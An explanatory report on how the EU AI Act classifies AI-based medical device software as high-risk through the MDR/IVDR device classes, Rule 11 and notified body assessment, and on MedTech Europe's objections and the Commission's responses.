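# MedTech Europe and the AI Act's High-Risk Classification of Medical Device Software

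## When does the AI Act treat a medical device as high-risk?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI and sets its strictest requirements for high-risk AI systems. Much medical software counts as high-risk, such as programs that look for tumours in scans or estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. This classification is based on older laws on medical devices, and MedTech Europe, the industry's European trade association, has objected to the result.

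MedTech Europe represents makers of medical devices, diagnostic tests and digital health products. Two older associations, Eucomed for devices and EDMA for diagnostics, formed the alliance in October 2012, according to MedTech Europe's *About us* page. Its members include more than 140 multinational companies and more than 45 other associations, and it says it represents about 38,000 businesses. Classification matters to those that build AI into their products, because most AI devices need an independent check before sale, according to guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), a committee of national authorities. Needing that check brings a device under the AI Act's high-risk rules.

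### Device classes and notified bodies

Two EU regulations govern medical devices. The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR, 2017/745) covers products from bandages to pacemakers, as well as software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. The In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Regulation (IVDR, 2017/746) covers tests on samples from the body, such as blood. Each has four risk classes, which from lowest to highest are I, IIa, IIb and III under the MDR, and A, B, C and D under the IVDR. A device's class depends on its intended purpose and inherent risks, according to the Commission's 2025 proposal to revise both regulations.

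A device's class determines who checks it. In the lowest class, the manufacturer usually checks the device alone and declares that it complies. In higher classes, the manufacturer must bring in a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, before putting on the CE marking that allows sale across the EU. The procedure is called conformity assessment, with or without a notified body.

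A notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system (its written procedures for designing, building and monitoring products), reviews technical documentation and carries out inspections. It reviews the documentation for only a sample of class IIa and IIb devices. The sample must include at least one representative device per category in class IIa and at least one per generic device group, a narrower grouping, in class IIb.

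### The two conditions of Article 6(1)

Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system in a product is high-risk when two conditions both hold. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a consultation text, describes them as follows.

1. The AI system is itself a product under one of the laws listed in Annex I of the AI Act, or its maker intends it as a safety component of such a product. The MDR and the IVDR are both on the list, along with laws on toys, lifts, gas appliances and much else.
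2. The product must undergo third-party conformity assessment under that law. For a medical device, this means that it needs a notified body.

AI that meets both conditions can be high-risk whether it comes inside a machine or separately, as a software update, an add-on or a remote service.

For software that a company sells on its own, the first condition is hardly a hurdle. A program for diagnosing disease from scans is a medical device in its own right, so it is the product, and nobody needs to ask whether it is also a safety component of something. Everything then hangs on whether its class requires a notified body. (Under Rule 11 of the MDR, which assigns software to classes, the answer is usually yes.)

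The MDCG went through the classes one by one in a question-and-answer document from June 2025. It endorsed the document jointly with the AI Board, the member states' committee under the AI Act, so it has two numbers, MDCG 2025-6 and AIB 2025-1. The document is not binding, and the MDCG calls the table non-exhaustive. The right-hand column applies only if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it.

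| Type of device | Notified body needed? | Article 6(1) conditions met? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I, except the kinds in the next row | No | No |
| MDR class I: sterile, measuring, or reusable surgical | Yes | Yes |
| MDR classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| MDR Annex XVI (products without a medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses) | Yes, except non-invasive products in class I | Yes, with the same exception |
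| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR classes B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
| In-house devices under Article 5(5) of the MDR or IVDR | No | No |

Two of these rows are a little odd because the notified body assesses only part of the device. Under Article 52(7) of the MDR, it assesses only the measuring aspects of a class I device with a measuring function, and only the sterility of a sterile one. This is still third-party assessment, and the MDCG counts it, so an AI system in a device of the lowest class can be high-risk even though the notified body doesn't assess the device as a whole.

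Article 6(1) also has an odd result for hospitals. A hospital that builds a program only for its own use needs no notified body if it meets the conditions of Article 5(5), so the program falls outside Article 6(1). Two programs could read the same kind of scan, and only the one for sale would be high-risk. The MDCG seems to have been uneasy about this, since it pointed to the possible risks of in-house AI and promised more guidance. Article 6(1) depends directly on the procedure a device must go through, and only indirectly, through the device's class, on how dangerous it is.

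### "High-risk" in two senses

A class IIa device is medium-risk under device law, but it becomes "high-risk" under the AI Act because it needs a notified body. The MDCG added that a device's class under the MDR or IVDR determines whether the AI is high-risk, but high-risk status under the AI Act never raises the device's class.

The legislators had made the same point in the preamble to the AI Act. Under *Recital 51*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a product's high-risk status under the Act "should not necessarily mean" that it is high-risk under its own sectoral law. The recital refers in particular to the MDR and the IVDR, where third-party assessment "is provided for medium-risk and high-risk products".

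A high-risk classification under the AI Act does not move a device into class III, but that won't satisfy manufacturers who think medium-risk products should not carry high-risk duties. The Act applies the same label to a class IIa program and a class III implant with AI in it. Recital 51 makes it hard to argue that the legislators included medium-risk devices by accident, because it explicitly acknowledges that they are covered.

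### AI inside a hardware device

When the AI is one part of a larger machine, it matters whether that part is a safety component. The law on this point changed with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. Parliament and the Council thought the old definition of a safety component was too unclear for companies to apply, and feared that it would make more systems high-risk than the risks justified.

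In the wording now in force, Article 3(14) gives two ways for part of a product or AI system to count as a safety component. Either it "fulfils a safety function", or its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people's health and safety, or property. That much is old. The new text spells out what a safety function is: the part has one if its "intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property. (The Commission had already read the old definition this way in its draft guidelines.)

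Bedside infusion pumps, which feed medicine into a vein at a set rate, fall in class IIa or IIb, so a notified body has to assess them. Whether an AI system in the pump is high-risk then depends on what it is for. If the maker includes an AI system to prevent harm by monitoring the pressure in the line and stopping the pump when it detects a blockage, the system is high-risk because its safety function makes it a safety component.

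A different AI system in the same pump might learn which menus the nurses on a ward open most often and move them to the top of the screen. If it fails, the nurses scroll a bit more. As long as it cannot hide an alarm or alter a dose, it is not a safety component and is not high-risk.

An AI system can be a safety component even if it has no safety function. The European Commission counts AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently as a safety component if a fault could lead to carbon monoxide, explosion or fire. By the same reasoning, an AI system that tunes the pump's motor to save battery is a safety component if a fault could make the motor race and overdose the patient. None of the Commission's examples on this point is a medical device, but extending its reasoning to the pump is fairly safe.

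One half of the definition, whether a system has a safety function, depends on the purpose the manufacturer gives it in the instructions for use, technical documentation and sales material. The manufacturer has much less control over the other half, whether the system's failure would endanger someone, because that depends on how the product is built and not on the wording of the manual. The Commission reads "failure" broadly, to include false negatives, false positives, gradual drift in performance and answers that come too late. The danger must be more than theoretical, and mere inconvenience or financial loss does not count.

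The Digital Omnibus on AI also added new paragraphs to Article 6. Under paragraph 1a, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component. Under paragraph 1b, however, a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The change makes the classification of the pump's menu system somewhat more certain but makes no difference to the battery system.

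Software that is itself the medical device also appears to remain high-risk under paragraphs 1a and 1c. Paragraph 1a narrows the meaning of "safety component", but a stand-alone diagnostic program can be high-risk without being one. Paragraph 1c disregards third-party assessment that a product needs solely because of risks other than those to health and safety. Its examples are radio spectrum and electromagnetic interference, whereas notified bodies assess medical devices because of the harm they can do to patients.

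### The separate route through Annex III

An AI system can also be high-risk under Article 6(2), which does not depend on product law. It applies to the uses of AI listed in Annex III of the Act, including some in hiring, policing and access to public services. Annex III also lists emergency patient triage.

The Annex III route is less strict than the Article 6(1) route in two ways. First, under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if its provider (the AI Act's word for the company that develops a system or has it developed, and sells it under its own name) shows that the system poses no significant risk. The provider must still document the assessment and register the system. Article 6(1) has no such exemption. Second, for every Annex III use except biometrics, the provider checks its own compliance, without a notified body.

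Software that ranks emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor can fall under both routes. The MDCG used emergency triage as its example, and said that if the tool qualifies as a medical device, it goes through the conformity assessment for Article 6(1), which is the one in the MDR. Parliament and the Council have since written the same rule into Article 43(3) of the AI Act. If the tool is not a medical device, the provider assesses it internally.

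A "No" in the table above rules out high-risk status only under Article 6(1). A class I device sold for a use listed in Annex III could still be high-risk under Article 6(2).

### What high-risk status adds

The duties for high-risk AI in medical devices start on 2 August 2028, after a postponement. By then a manufacturer will have to:

- run a risk management process through the whole life of the system, covering bias and threats to fundamental rights as well as physical harm (Article 9);
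- train and test the system on data that represent the patients it is meant for, and examine those data for bias (Article 10);
- document how the system was designed, trained and tested (Article 11);
- build in automatic logging of events over the system's lifetime (Article 12);
- give hospitals and other users instructions good enough to interpret the output correctly (Article 13);
- design the system so that a person can oversee it (Article 14);
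- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).

Articles 17 and 72 also require a quality management system and monitoring after sale. Some of these duties take judgement to apply in a medical setting. For example, human oversight usually means a person can step in, but the MDCG warned that a highly autonomous surgical system should not allow intervention at critical moments of an operation if intervening would put the patient at risk.

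Less of this is new to device manufacturers than the list suggests, because the MDR and IVDR already require risk management, technical documentation, a quality management system, sound clinical data and post-market surveillance. According to the MDCG, however, they do not explicitly address the risks specific to AI. The AI Act adds most on training data, logging and fundamental rights.

Two articles of the AI Act are meant to prevent duplicate work where it overlaps with the MDR or IVDR. Article 8(2) lets the manufacturer include the AI Act's testing, reporting and documentation in the files and procedures it already keeps under those regulations, and the MDCG strongly encourages manufacturers to do so. For technical documentation, Article 11(2) requires a single set covering both laws. Merging the files reduces paperwork, but the device must still meet every requirement of both laws.

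Article 43(3) covers products under the laws listed in Section A of Annex I, which include both medical device regulations. Manufacturers must follow the conformity assessment procedure in the relevant device regulation, and the AI requirements form part of that assessment. There is therefore one procedure, and normally one notified body, which examines the AI alongside the rest of the device. The sampling rules for classes IIa and IIb also apply, so the notified body does not have to review the technical file of every AI device in those classes.

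The arrangement depends on notified bodies that know enough about AI. Under the 2026 wording, those already working under device law may also assess AI requirements if the authorities have checked their competence and independence against certain points of Article 31 of the AI Act. They must also apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties begin.

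## Why does most medical AI software need a notified body?

A medical device's class determines whether it needs a notified body, and for software the class comes mainly from Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the MDR. Rule 11 has three branches, and only the last, which covers very little software, leads to class I.

### The three branches of Rule 11

The first branch covers software whose output people use "to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes". This software is in class IIa unless those decisions could cause serious harm. It is in class IIb if they could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in someone's health.

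The second branch covers software that monitors physiological processes. This software is also in class IIa, but it moves up to class IIb if it monitors vital signs, such as breathing or heart rate, and a change in them could put the patient in immediate danger. Under the third branch, all other software is in class I.

The authorities read the first branch so broadly that little is left in the "all other software" category. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), known as MDCG 2019-11 and last revised in June 2025, the first branch describes how all medical device software works. Software is a medical device only if it has a medical purpose, and it's hard to think of a medical purpose that doesn't involve informing a decision about diagnosis or treatment. A program that estimates the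 risk of a future disease falls under the first branch, and so does most monitoring software, because somebody acts on the readings.

Lawyers who advise manufacturers report the same result. The German law firm Gleiss Lutz finds that Rule 11 leaves virtually no medical device software in class I. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, finds that the rule has often put products in class IIa or IIb, higher than anticipated.

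Manufacturers can choose between classes IIa, IIb and III using a grid that the MDCG adapted from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. The class depends on how serious the patient's situation is and how much the software's output matters to the clinical decision. In the IMDRF's terms, software "drives" clinical management when its output guides the next test or treatment, and only "informs" it when the output will not trigger any immediate or near-term action.

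| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

The grid is a guide to the first branch only, so it has no class I cell. Other rules can raise the class, because the strictest applicable rule determines it. Software that controls hardware is in at least the same class as the hardware. Software for contraception is in class IIb under Rule 15, and closed-loop systems, which use their own diagnostic readings to steer the treatment, are in class III under Rule 22.

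### Self-certification under the old directive

Rule 11 had no counterpart in the Medical Devices Directive (93/42/EEC), which the MDR replaced in May 2021. Under the directive, the class of a powered device depended largely on the energy or substances it exchanged with the body, and software exchanges neither. Unless a program allowed "direct diagnosis" or monitored vital processes, it usually fell into class I, the default for active devices, and its manufacturer could certify it without a notified body. The legislators added Rule 11 to address indirect harm, which results from what the MDCG calls "incorrect, incomplete, or delayed information".

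Some products from the directive's time can stay on the market, subject to conditions, until December 2027 if they are high-risk and until December 2028 if they are medium-risk, according to the European Commission's *Cost-savings* (2025), a staff paper on the planned revision of device law.

### Four products from start to finish

The MDCG gives worked examples but warns that a different intended purpose could change a product's class. We assume that each product below contains AI and that its maker sells it as a device in its own right, so its status under Article 6(1) depends only on whether it needs a notified body.

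The first product analyses brain scans of patients with acute stroke and gives a diagnosis that doctors use to choose the treatment, so the first branch applies. The product is in class III because it diagnoses stroke, which is a critical situation. It needs a notified body and is high-risk under the AI Act.

A chemotherapy planner calculates the dose for a particular patient. The MDCG lists such planners as medical devices but does not give their class. Cancer is a critical disease, so the planner would be in class IIb if its output drives the doctor's decision, or in class III if calculating the dose counts as treating. Either class makes it high-risk under the AI Act. A program that only ranks the available chemotherapy options for a doctor informs the decision, so it is in class IIa, which also makes it high-risk.

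An app that checks the position of a user's vertebrae for signs of back disease informs a diagnosis because its maker intends it to detect possible disease, even though a layperson might think of it as a wellness gadget. The MDCG puts software of this kind in class IIa, so the app needs a notified body and has the same AI Act status as the stroke program.

The fourth product helps users conceive. The user enters her temperature and the days of her period, and the app shows a red light for fertile days and green for infertile ones. The MDCG puts it in class I, so it needs no notified body and is not high-risk under Article 6(1). If the maker sold the same calculation as a contraceptive, Rule 15 would put it in class IIb and it would become high-risk.

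Small differences in purpose can change the device class of software without changing whether it is high-risk under the AI Act, because classes IIa, IIb and III all require a notified body. Software that scores depression from a patient's symptoms is in class IIb, because it diagnoses a serious condition. Cognitive therapy software is in class IIa if a specialist uses its results to choose the therapy, but in class III if it adapts the therapy by itself.

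The IVDR has no equivalent of Rule 11, so software for tests on samples follows the general IVDR rules, and its class depends on what the test is for. Software that sorts cervical smears into normal and suspicious is in class C, as is software that estimates the risk of Down's syndrome mainly from blood markers. Software that interprets HIV antibody tests is in class D. All three need a notified body. Software that only operates a laboratory analyser takes the analyser's class. This can be class A, and non-sterile class A devices do not need a notified body.

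### Counts of AI products by class

Radiology has the most useful numbers. *Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Radiology* (2025), a survey of AI products on the market, separates products certified under the MDR from those certified under the old directive. Under the MDR it counts 49 products in class IIa, 30 in class IIb and one in class I, so 79 of these 80 needed a notified body. Under the directive it counts 66 in class IIa, one in class IIb and 58 in class I, so the makers of nearly half could certify them alone. (Another 17 products had no certification or an unknown class.)

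Under current law, then, "most" understates the share of radiology software that needs a notified body. But radiology is also likely to have the fewest class I products, since reading scans is mostly diagnosis. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, published in May 2025, covers software that analyses images of the eye. Of 35 products approved in the EU, 23 were in class IIa, one was in class IIb and 10 were in class I. These figures do not separate products approved under the MDR from those approved under the directive, so some of the 10 may well date from before Rule 11. A count across all of medicine would be better evidence than either survey.

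An older count in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) identified 173 certified products as of March 2023. Around the time the law changed, new arrivals fell from a peak of 44 in 2020 to 24 in 2021 and four in 2022. The paper attributes the fall to both market saturation and the MDR's stricter requirements, but the figures don't show how much each contributed.

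Class III software seems to be very rare in practice. *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026) is a position paper from COCIR, the trade association for medical imaging, radiotherapy and health IT. In April 2026, COCIR found only three class III software items in EUDAMED, the EU's device database. All three were for programming implanted nerve stimulators and took their class from the implant, not from Rule 11. EUDAMED was still incomplete, because the Commission has been making its modules mandatory in stages. Still, the absence of any class III stroke program is striking, because the MDCG's example would put one in that class. Perhaps manufacturers describe such tools as helping doctors to read scans, which can put them in a lower class.

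### The complaint about up-classification

The industry calls the move into higher classes "up-classification". In its May 2026 position paper, *MDR/IVDR Revision*, MedTech Europe complains of "frequent up-classification without sufficient differentiation in clinical impact".

A move from class I to class IIa used to mean a notified body and its fees. For AI software, it now also means the full set of high-risk duties under the AI Act. Device law distinguishes between the higher classes and generally requires a clinical investigation only for the riskiest products, such as those in class III. Under the AI Act, the makers of the back app and the stroke program would face the same duties.

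Some clinicians also find the burden too heavy. In its *Proposal for a Revision of the Medical Device Regulation*, the European Association of Nuclear Medicine (EANM) asks for lighter clinical evidence requirements for low-risk software, because small companies often cannot afford extensive trials.

The main counterargument is that wrong information can injure patients as surely as faulty hardware can. *Regulatory classification of AI-enabled products for medical use*, a German-language article from July 2025, lists a bad treatment decision based on false output from diagnostic software alongside a broken artificial hip and an infected artificial heart valve. Having a doctor make the final decision offers little protection if the doctor relies on the software. When a program wrongly marks a scan as clear, a busy radiologist may look at it later, or less closely.

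COCIR replies that harm is less likely when a professional actually reviews the output. That is plausible, but the size of the reduction depends on how carefully the professional checks and whether they have time to. Rule 11 requires a notified body for both the stroke program and the back app, though the argument from wrong diagnoses justifies this far better for the stroke program.

### The proposed rewrite of Rule 11

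In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Rule 11 in COM(2025) 1023, its proposal to revise the MDR and IVDR. Parliament and the Council are still considering the proposal. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, quoted a Commission official as saying the aim was to match classes better to clinical risk and avoid up-classification. The Commission expects savings from the new classification rules but says it cannot reliably quantify them.

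The new text makes class I the default for medical software, with these exceptions:

- Class III: the output is for a critical situation with a risk of death or irreversible deterioration.
- Class IIb: the output is for a serious situation with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery, or it drives clinical management in a critical situation.
- Class IIa: the output is for a non-serious situation, or it drives clinical management in a serious situation, or it informs clinical management in a critical or serious one.

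Every situation is critical, serious or non-serious, so it is hard to see what is left for class I.

For AI Act status, only the border between class I and class IIa matters. A program that dropped into class I would fall outside Article 6(1), but one that dropped from class III to class IIa would still be high-risk. The Commission's text barely moves that border, if at all. It would lighten the notified body's review of class IIa devices, but they would still need one. (Another part of the same proposal would change how the AI Act applies to medical devices in general.)

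Three industry associations have criticised the wording. One of them, COCIR, writes that "Class I appears not possible following the proposed rule." It adds that the exceptions overlap and that the strictest one applies. A program that only informs doctors in a critical situation should be in class IIa, but if there is a risk of death it might also meet the description of class III. COCIR also points out that the Commission claims to follow the IMDRF's 2025 guidance while using the terms "inform" and "drive" from a 2014 document. Manufacturers could influence the class by choosing between those two words when they describe their products.

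Bitkom, the German digital industry association, warns of "systematic up-classification" in *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026) and says the exceptions "effectively deprive" class I "of practical relevance". It wants a legal definition of "inform clinical management". Under that definition, the software would have to support a professional's decision, could not select or change a treatment by itself, and could not be meant for use without further clinical judgement.

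MedTech Europe is milder. It calls the revision "a necessary step" but finds the language "unclear and open to interpretation". Its amendment restores the words "treat or diagnose" from the IMDRF grid and shortens the list of exceptions. Three of the grid's nine cells would move from class IIa to class I: software that informs clinical management in a serious situation, and software that informs or drives it in a non-serious one.

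COCIR would drop "inform" and "drive" altogether and make the class depend on whether a healthcare professional oversees the output. All software for non-serious situations would be in class I, including programs that predict migraines or help manage cholesterol. For critical and serious situations, software would be in class IIa with oversight and in class III or IIb without it. (COCIR would actually prefer to have no class III for independent software, since hardware that made the same diagnosis would be in class IIb at most.)

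The table applies each text to three of the products above. It assumes that the back app deals with a non-serious condition and only flags early signs, without making a diagnosis.

| Product | Current guidance | Commission's proposal | MedTech Europe's amendment | COCIR's main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis, with a doctor's oversight | III | III | III | IIa |
| Ranking of chemotherapy options, with a doctor's oversight | IIa | IIa, or III if the exceptions overlap | IIa | IIa |
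| Back app | IIa | IIa | I | I |

Only the back app would escape high-risk status under Article 6(1), and only under the two industry texts. A manufacturer could also get around COCIR's test by writing professional oversight into the instructions, as easily as it could write "inform". COCIR answers that authorities can check whether somebody really reviews the output and has the power to overrule it.

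None of the three associations defends its version of Rule 11 by arguing that it would make fewer products high-risk under the AI Act. Bitkom discusses the Act's high-risk rules at length, supporting the change to the Act in the Commission's proposal and asking for AI medical devices to be excluded from Annex III, but it makes these points separately from its case on Rule 11. On Rule 11, Bitkom and COCIR refer to the Act mainly for its concept of human oversight, and COCIR says it does not want to import the Act's legal framework into device classification. MedTech Europe presents up-classification purely as a problem of device law. Its submission on the device revision, *Call for Evidence for European Commission's Public Consultation on EU rules* (2025), asked for a single conformity assessment under the AI Act and device law but did not mention Rule 11. The MDCG, rather than the associations,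 spelled out the connection between device class and high-risk status, in a 2025 table. MedTech Europe's amendment would still take some AI software out of the high-risk category, whether or not that is its purpose.

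## What did MedTech Europe object to, and how has the Commission answered?

In September 2020, before the Commission had proposed the AI Act, MedTech Europe (2020) responded to an early outline of the options. It initially asked the EU to explicitly exclude medical devices covered by the MDR and IVDR from any general AI law, and to define "high risk AI" as narrowly as possible.

MedTech Europe argued that device law already dealt with the risks the Commission had listed. The Commission worried, for example, that product safety law assumes "static" products, whereas AI systems can change after sale. The group replied that manufacturers already have to assess how changes affect safety, even when the software keeps learning, and to work out the process with their notified body. That is a fair answer on physical safety, but the group's list of risks covered by existing law had no entry for bias,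 which later became one of the AI Act's main additions to device law.

By December 2022, when the Council had agreed its version of the Act, MedTech Europe was asking for less. It wanted AI requirements to count as fulfilled to the extent that device law already addressed them. The final Act lets manufacturers merge paperwork but waives no requirement. In *Medical technology industry perspective on the final AI Act* (2024), a response to Parliament's vote that March, MedTech Europe accepted that many AI products in healthcare "will qualify as high-risk AI systems". It asked for guidelines, standards that fit with those for devices, a single conformity assessment and a clear route for clinical studies.

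Since then the association has mostly objected to the consequences of high-risk status rather than to the status itself. Its position paper of 20 August 2025, *The medical technology industry's views on simplification of EU digital legislation*, contains six requests on AI, none of which would change Article 6(1).

### The 2025 consultation

Article 6(5) of the AI Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. To prepare them, the Commission ran a consultation from 6 June to 18 July 2025. It asked companies, authorities, researchers and civil society for examples of AI systems and for points that needed explaining. It also wanted material for later guidelines on the high-risk duties themselves. The questionnaire, as reproduced in CPME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk*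 (2025), had five parts:

1. Article 6(1): the concept of a safety component, and each category of product in Annex I.
2. Article 6(2): the uses listed in Annex III, and the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk.
3. General questions: the meaning of "intended purpose", and overlaps between Annex I and Annex III.
4. Duties: the requirements for high-risk systems, the obligations of the companies that provide them and the organisations that use them, and the concept of "substantial modification".
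5. The annual review of Annex III and of the list of banned practices.

Guidelines cannot change the Act, so the consultation's part on Article 6(1) covered how to apply the test, not whether every device that needs a notified body should be high-risk. Most of MedTech Europe's complaints belonged in the part on duties, where the Commission asked which requirements needed clarifying against other EU laws. The law firm Greenberg Traurig also told its healthcare clients, in *EU Commission Consultation on High-Risk AI Systems*, that the Commission wanted to hear about overlaps with the MDR, the burden of conformity assessment and the availability of notified bodies.

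MedTech Europe's answers to the consultation, if it sent any, do not appear to be public. The position paper of 20 August came out a month after the consultation closed and was about the Commission's plans to simplify digital law. A press release of 1 August, MedTech Europe's *One year of AI Act* (2025), marked the anniversary of the Act's entry into force. Both documents show the association's views at the time, but neither is a reply to the questionnaire.

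The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations, did reply, on the last day. It answered only on duties and the annual review, so it took no position on Article 6(1). Its main worry was liability. CPME wants full indemnity for doctors who use an AI system as they were trained and instructed to, and new liability rules for algorithms that keep learning. (In 2020, MedTech Europe had called the existing Product Liability Directive the right framework.)

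The doctors also asked for medical regulators to have access to the algorithm after a complaint, while respecting trade secrets. They wanted training for users before an AI system enters a healthcare setting, and guidelines on contracts, because manufacturers can know far more about a product than the people who buy it. Unlike MedTech Europe, which wanted to cut duplicate duties, the doctors mostly wanted manufacturers to take on more.

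### Duplicated risk management

The AI Act and device law both require risk management, so MedTech Europe fears duplicate work and, more seriously, conflicting standards. Manufacturers typically follow ISO 14971, an international standard for managing medical device risks. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing AI standards for all sectors, and a method that satisfies ISO 14971 might not satisfy theirs.

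MedTech Europe asked the Commission to confirm that following device standards can fulfil the AI Act's obligations. It repeated the request in its *Digital Omnibus Consultation* (March 2026), but added the words "where appropriate".

In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission responded to the general complaint about duplication. It pointed to the provisions that let manufacturers build on their existing risk and quality management systems, and to Article 40, which requires AI standards to be consistent with product standards. It concluded that these provisions avoid "any possible duplication of compliance efforts".

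The Commission did not say whether ISO 14971 would be enough for the AI part of a shared risk file. It probably would not be, because a device standard could substitute for the AI Act's requirements only if it also covered bias and fundamental rights. The MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025) lists both among the risks to assess.

In March 2026 the association made a similar complaint about data protection. The Commission had proposed a new Article 4a that would let companies use sensitive personal data, such as health records, to find and correct bias. MedTech Europe strongly supports the idea but says several safeguards go beyond the EU's general data protection law. One bars third parties from accessing the data, but the association wants manufacturers to remain free to use outside data processors.

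### "Substantial modification" and "significant change"

Manufacturers update software often, so it matters which updates require a new assessment. The AI Act requires one after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Device law and its guidance use the terms "substantial change" and "significant change" instead.

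MedTech Europe expects notified bodies and national authorities to disagree about which updates require a new assessment, so some manufacturers would have to repeat an assessment for a routine update. It wants the Commission to align the AI Act's term with the device terms and to explain how these terms apply to algorithms that keep learning. It suggested that revising the MDCG's document could do this.

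The MDCG did not align the terms. It called "substantial modification" an "autonomous concept" of the AI Act and put off the question of how it applies to devices until the Commission issues guidelines. It did give manufacturers much of what they want on learning algorithms. If a manufacturer sets out future changes in the technical documentation and they are assessed in the original conformity assessment, they are not substantial modifications, nor do they count as changes to the certified device under the MDR.

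A program that looks for nodules in lung scans might retrain on new scans every three months. If the manufacturer described the retraining in advance, with limits on how far performance may shift, and the notified body accepted the plan, the manufacturer can release each new version without another assessment. If the manufacturer wants the program to look for heart disease as well, the intended purpose changes and the plan does not cover the change. MedTech Europe's complaint is strongest in the difficult cases between these two, such as an unplanned switch to a new type of model for the same task. The Commission's draft guidelines do not address the complaint because they cover only classification.

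A third term is "significant changes" in design. Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market when the high-risk duties begin has to meet them only if its design changes significantly after that date. But the MDCG pointed out that "placing on the market" refers to each individual product, not to the model, so a unit first sold after the start date has to comply even if its design is years old.

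### "Safety component"

In March 2026 MedTech Europe added an objection that relates more directly to classification. It wrote that the term "safety component" does "not correspond to any established concept under MDR/IVDR" and asked for a definition aligned with device terminology.

Two months later, the European Commission took the opposite position in its draft guidelines. It said that the term has its own meaning in the AI Act, and that definitions in product laws are irrelevant to classification under Article 6(1), because the term should mean the same in every sector. That is sensible for a list of laws covering products from toys to pressure equipment. MedTech Europe's request for alignment also has a problem, because by its own account device law has no equivalent concept. Parliament and the Council have since clarified the definition, but the draft guidelines still give hardware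 manufacturers no medical examples.

The objection has little bearing on stand-alone software, which is itself the device.

Other industries have gone further. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association for software companies, argued in its *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026) that an AI system is not a safety component if a person reviews its output and it cannot act directly on whatever it analyses. In hospitals, this test could exempt AI in a bedside monitor that warns nurses when a patient's oxygen level falls, even though a missed warning could kill the patient. MedTech Europe has not asked for anything similar in its papers on the Act.

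### Devices in clinical investigations

Manufacturers often have to test a new device on patients before they can put the CE marking on it. Under the MDR and IVDR, a device in such a study is not yet on the market, but the AI Act has no explicit equivalent rule. In 2024 MedTech Europe feared that authorities might therefore treat the start of a study as "putting into service" and demand a CE marking under the AI Act. Manufacturers would then need the marking before they could run the study required to get it. The association has asked for an explicit exemption since then.

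The MDCG largely agrees with the outcome the industry wants. It wrote that the AI Act does not apply to systems not yet on the market or in service, and that a clinical investigation counts as real-world testing, which the Act allows if the study complies with the MDR or IVDR.

MedTech Europe replied that the MDCG's document is neither binding nor an official position of the Commission. This is correct, and the law is less clear than the MDCG's answer suggests. Article 2(8), as adopted in 2024, exempts testing before sale, except for real-world testing, and the Act's detailed rules on real-world testing were written for the uses in Annex III. It is hard to imagine an authority requiring a CE marking before the study needed to obtain it, but a company planning an expensive trial would reasonably prefer an explicit rule.

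The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI opened real-world testing to medical devices. MedTech Europe called this an improvement but still wanted the exemption, partly so that manufacturers would not have to follow two sets of rules for the same study.

### Notified bodies, standards and the start date

MedTech Europe worries that too few notified bodies will be able to assess AI, and that the route to becoming one under the AI Act is unclear. In August 2025 it cited reports that a fairly low proportion of notified bodies planned to apply. Regulators also disagreed about whether a notified body for devices needed a full designation under the AI Act or only the right technology codes, which show the kinds of product it is competent to assess. The EU has already extended the deadlines of the MDR and IVDR four times, which MedTech Europe blames largely on slow designation of notified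 bodies.

MedTech Europe's proposed remedies have not been entirely consistent. In its press release of 1 August 2025, the association asked for new technology codes specific to AI, but in its position paper of 20 August it asked for permission to use the existing ones. In both, it wanted notified bodies for devices to be able to assess AI without starting from scratch.

It has got much of this. The Commission proposed a single application for designation under both laws, and the 2026 amendments let existing notified bodies for devices assess AI, subject to a competence check. MedTech Europe welcomed the single application, but warned that notified bodies would still have to compete for scarce AI specialists. A simpler form does nothing about that. (The association's preferred solution was to move devices to Section B of Annex I, which would change much more than designation.)

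The harmonised standards were also late. Manufacturers that follow them are presumed to comply with the Act, so without the standards a company has to work out for itself what, say, "appropriate" accuracy means. In August 2025 MedTech Europe expected the standards only in 2026, too late for duties that were then due to start on 2 August 2027. It asked for a new date of 2 August 2029 for AI under the MDR and IVDR. It also wanted the EU to prefer international standards, because manufacturers that sell worldwide would otherwise have to follow two sets.

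In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties for products under Annex I begin twelve months after it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, and on 2 August 2028 at the latest. In March 2026 MedTech Europe called even that date unrealistic. It now asked for the duties to begin two years after a formal declaration that the standards, the guidance and enough notified bodies were in place.

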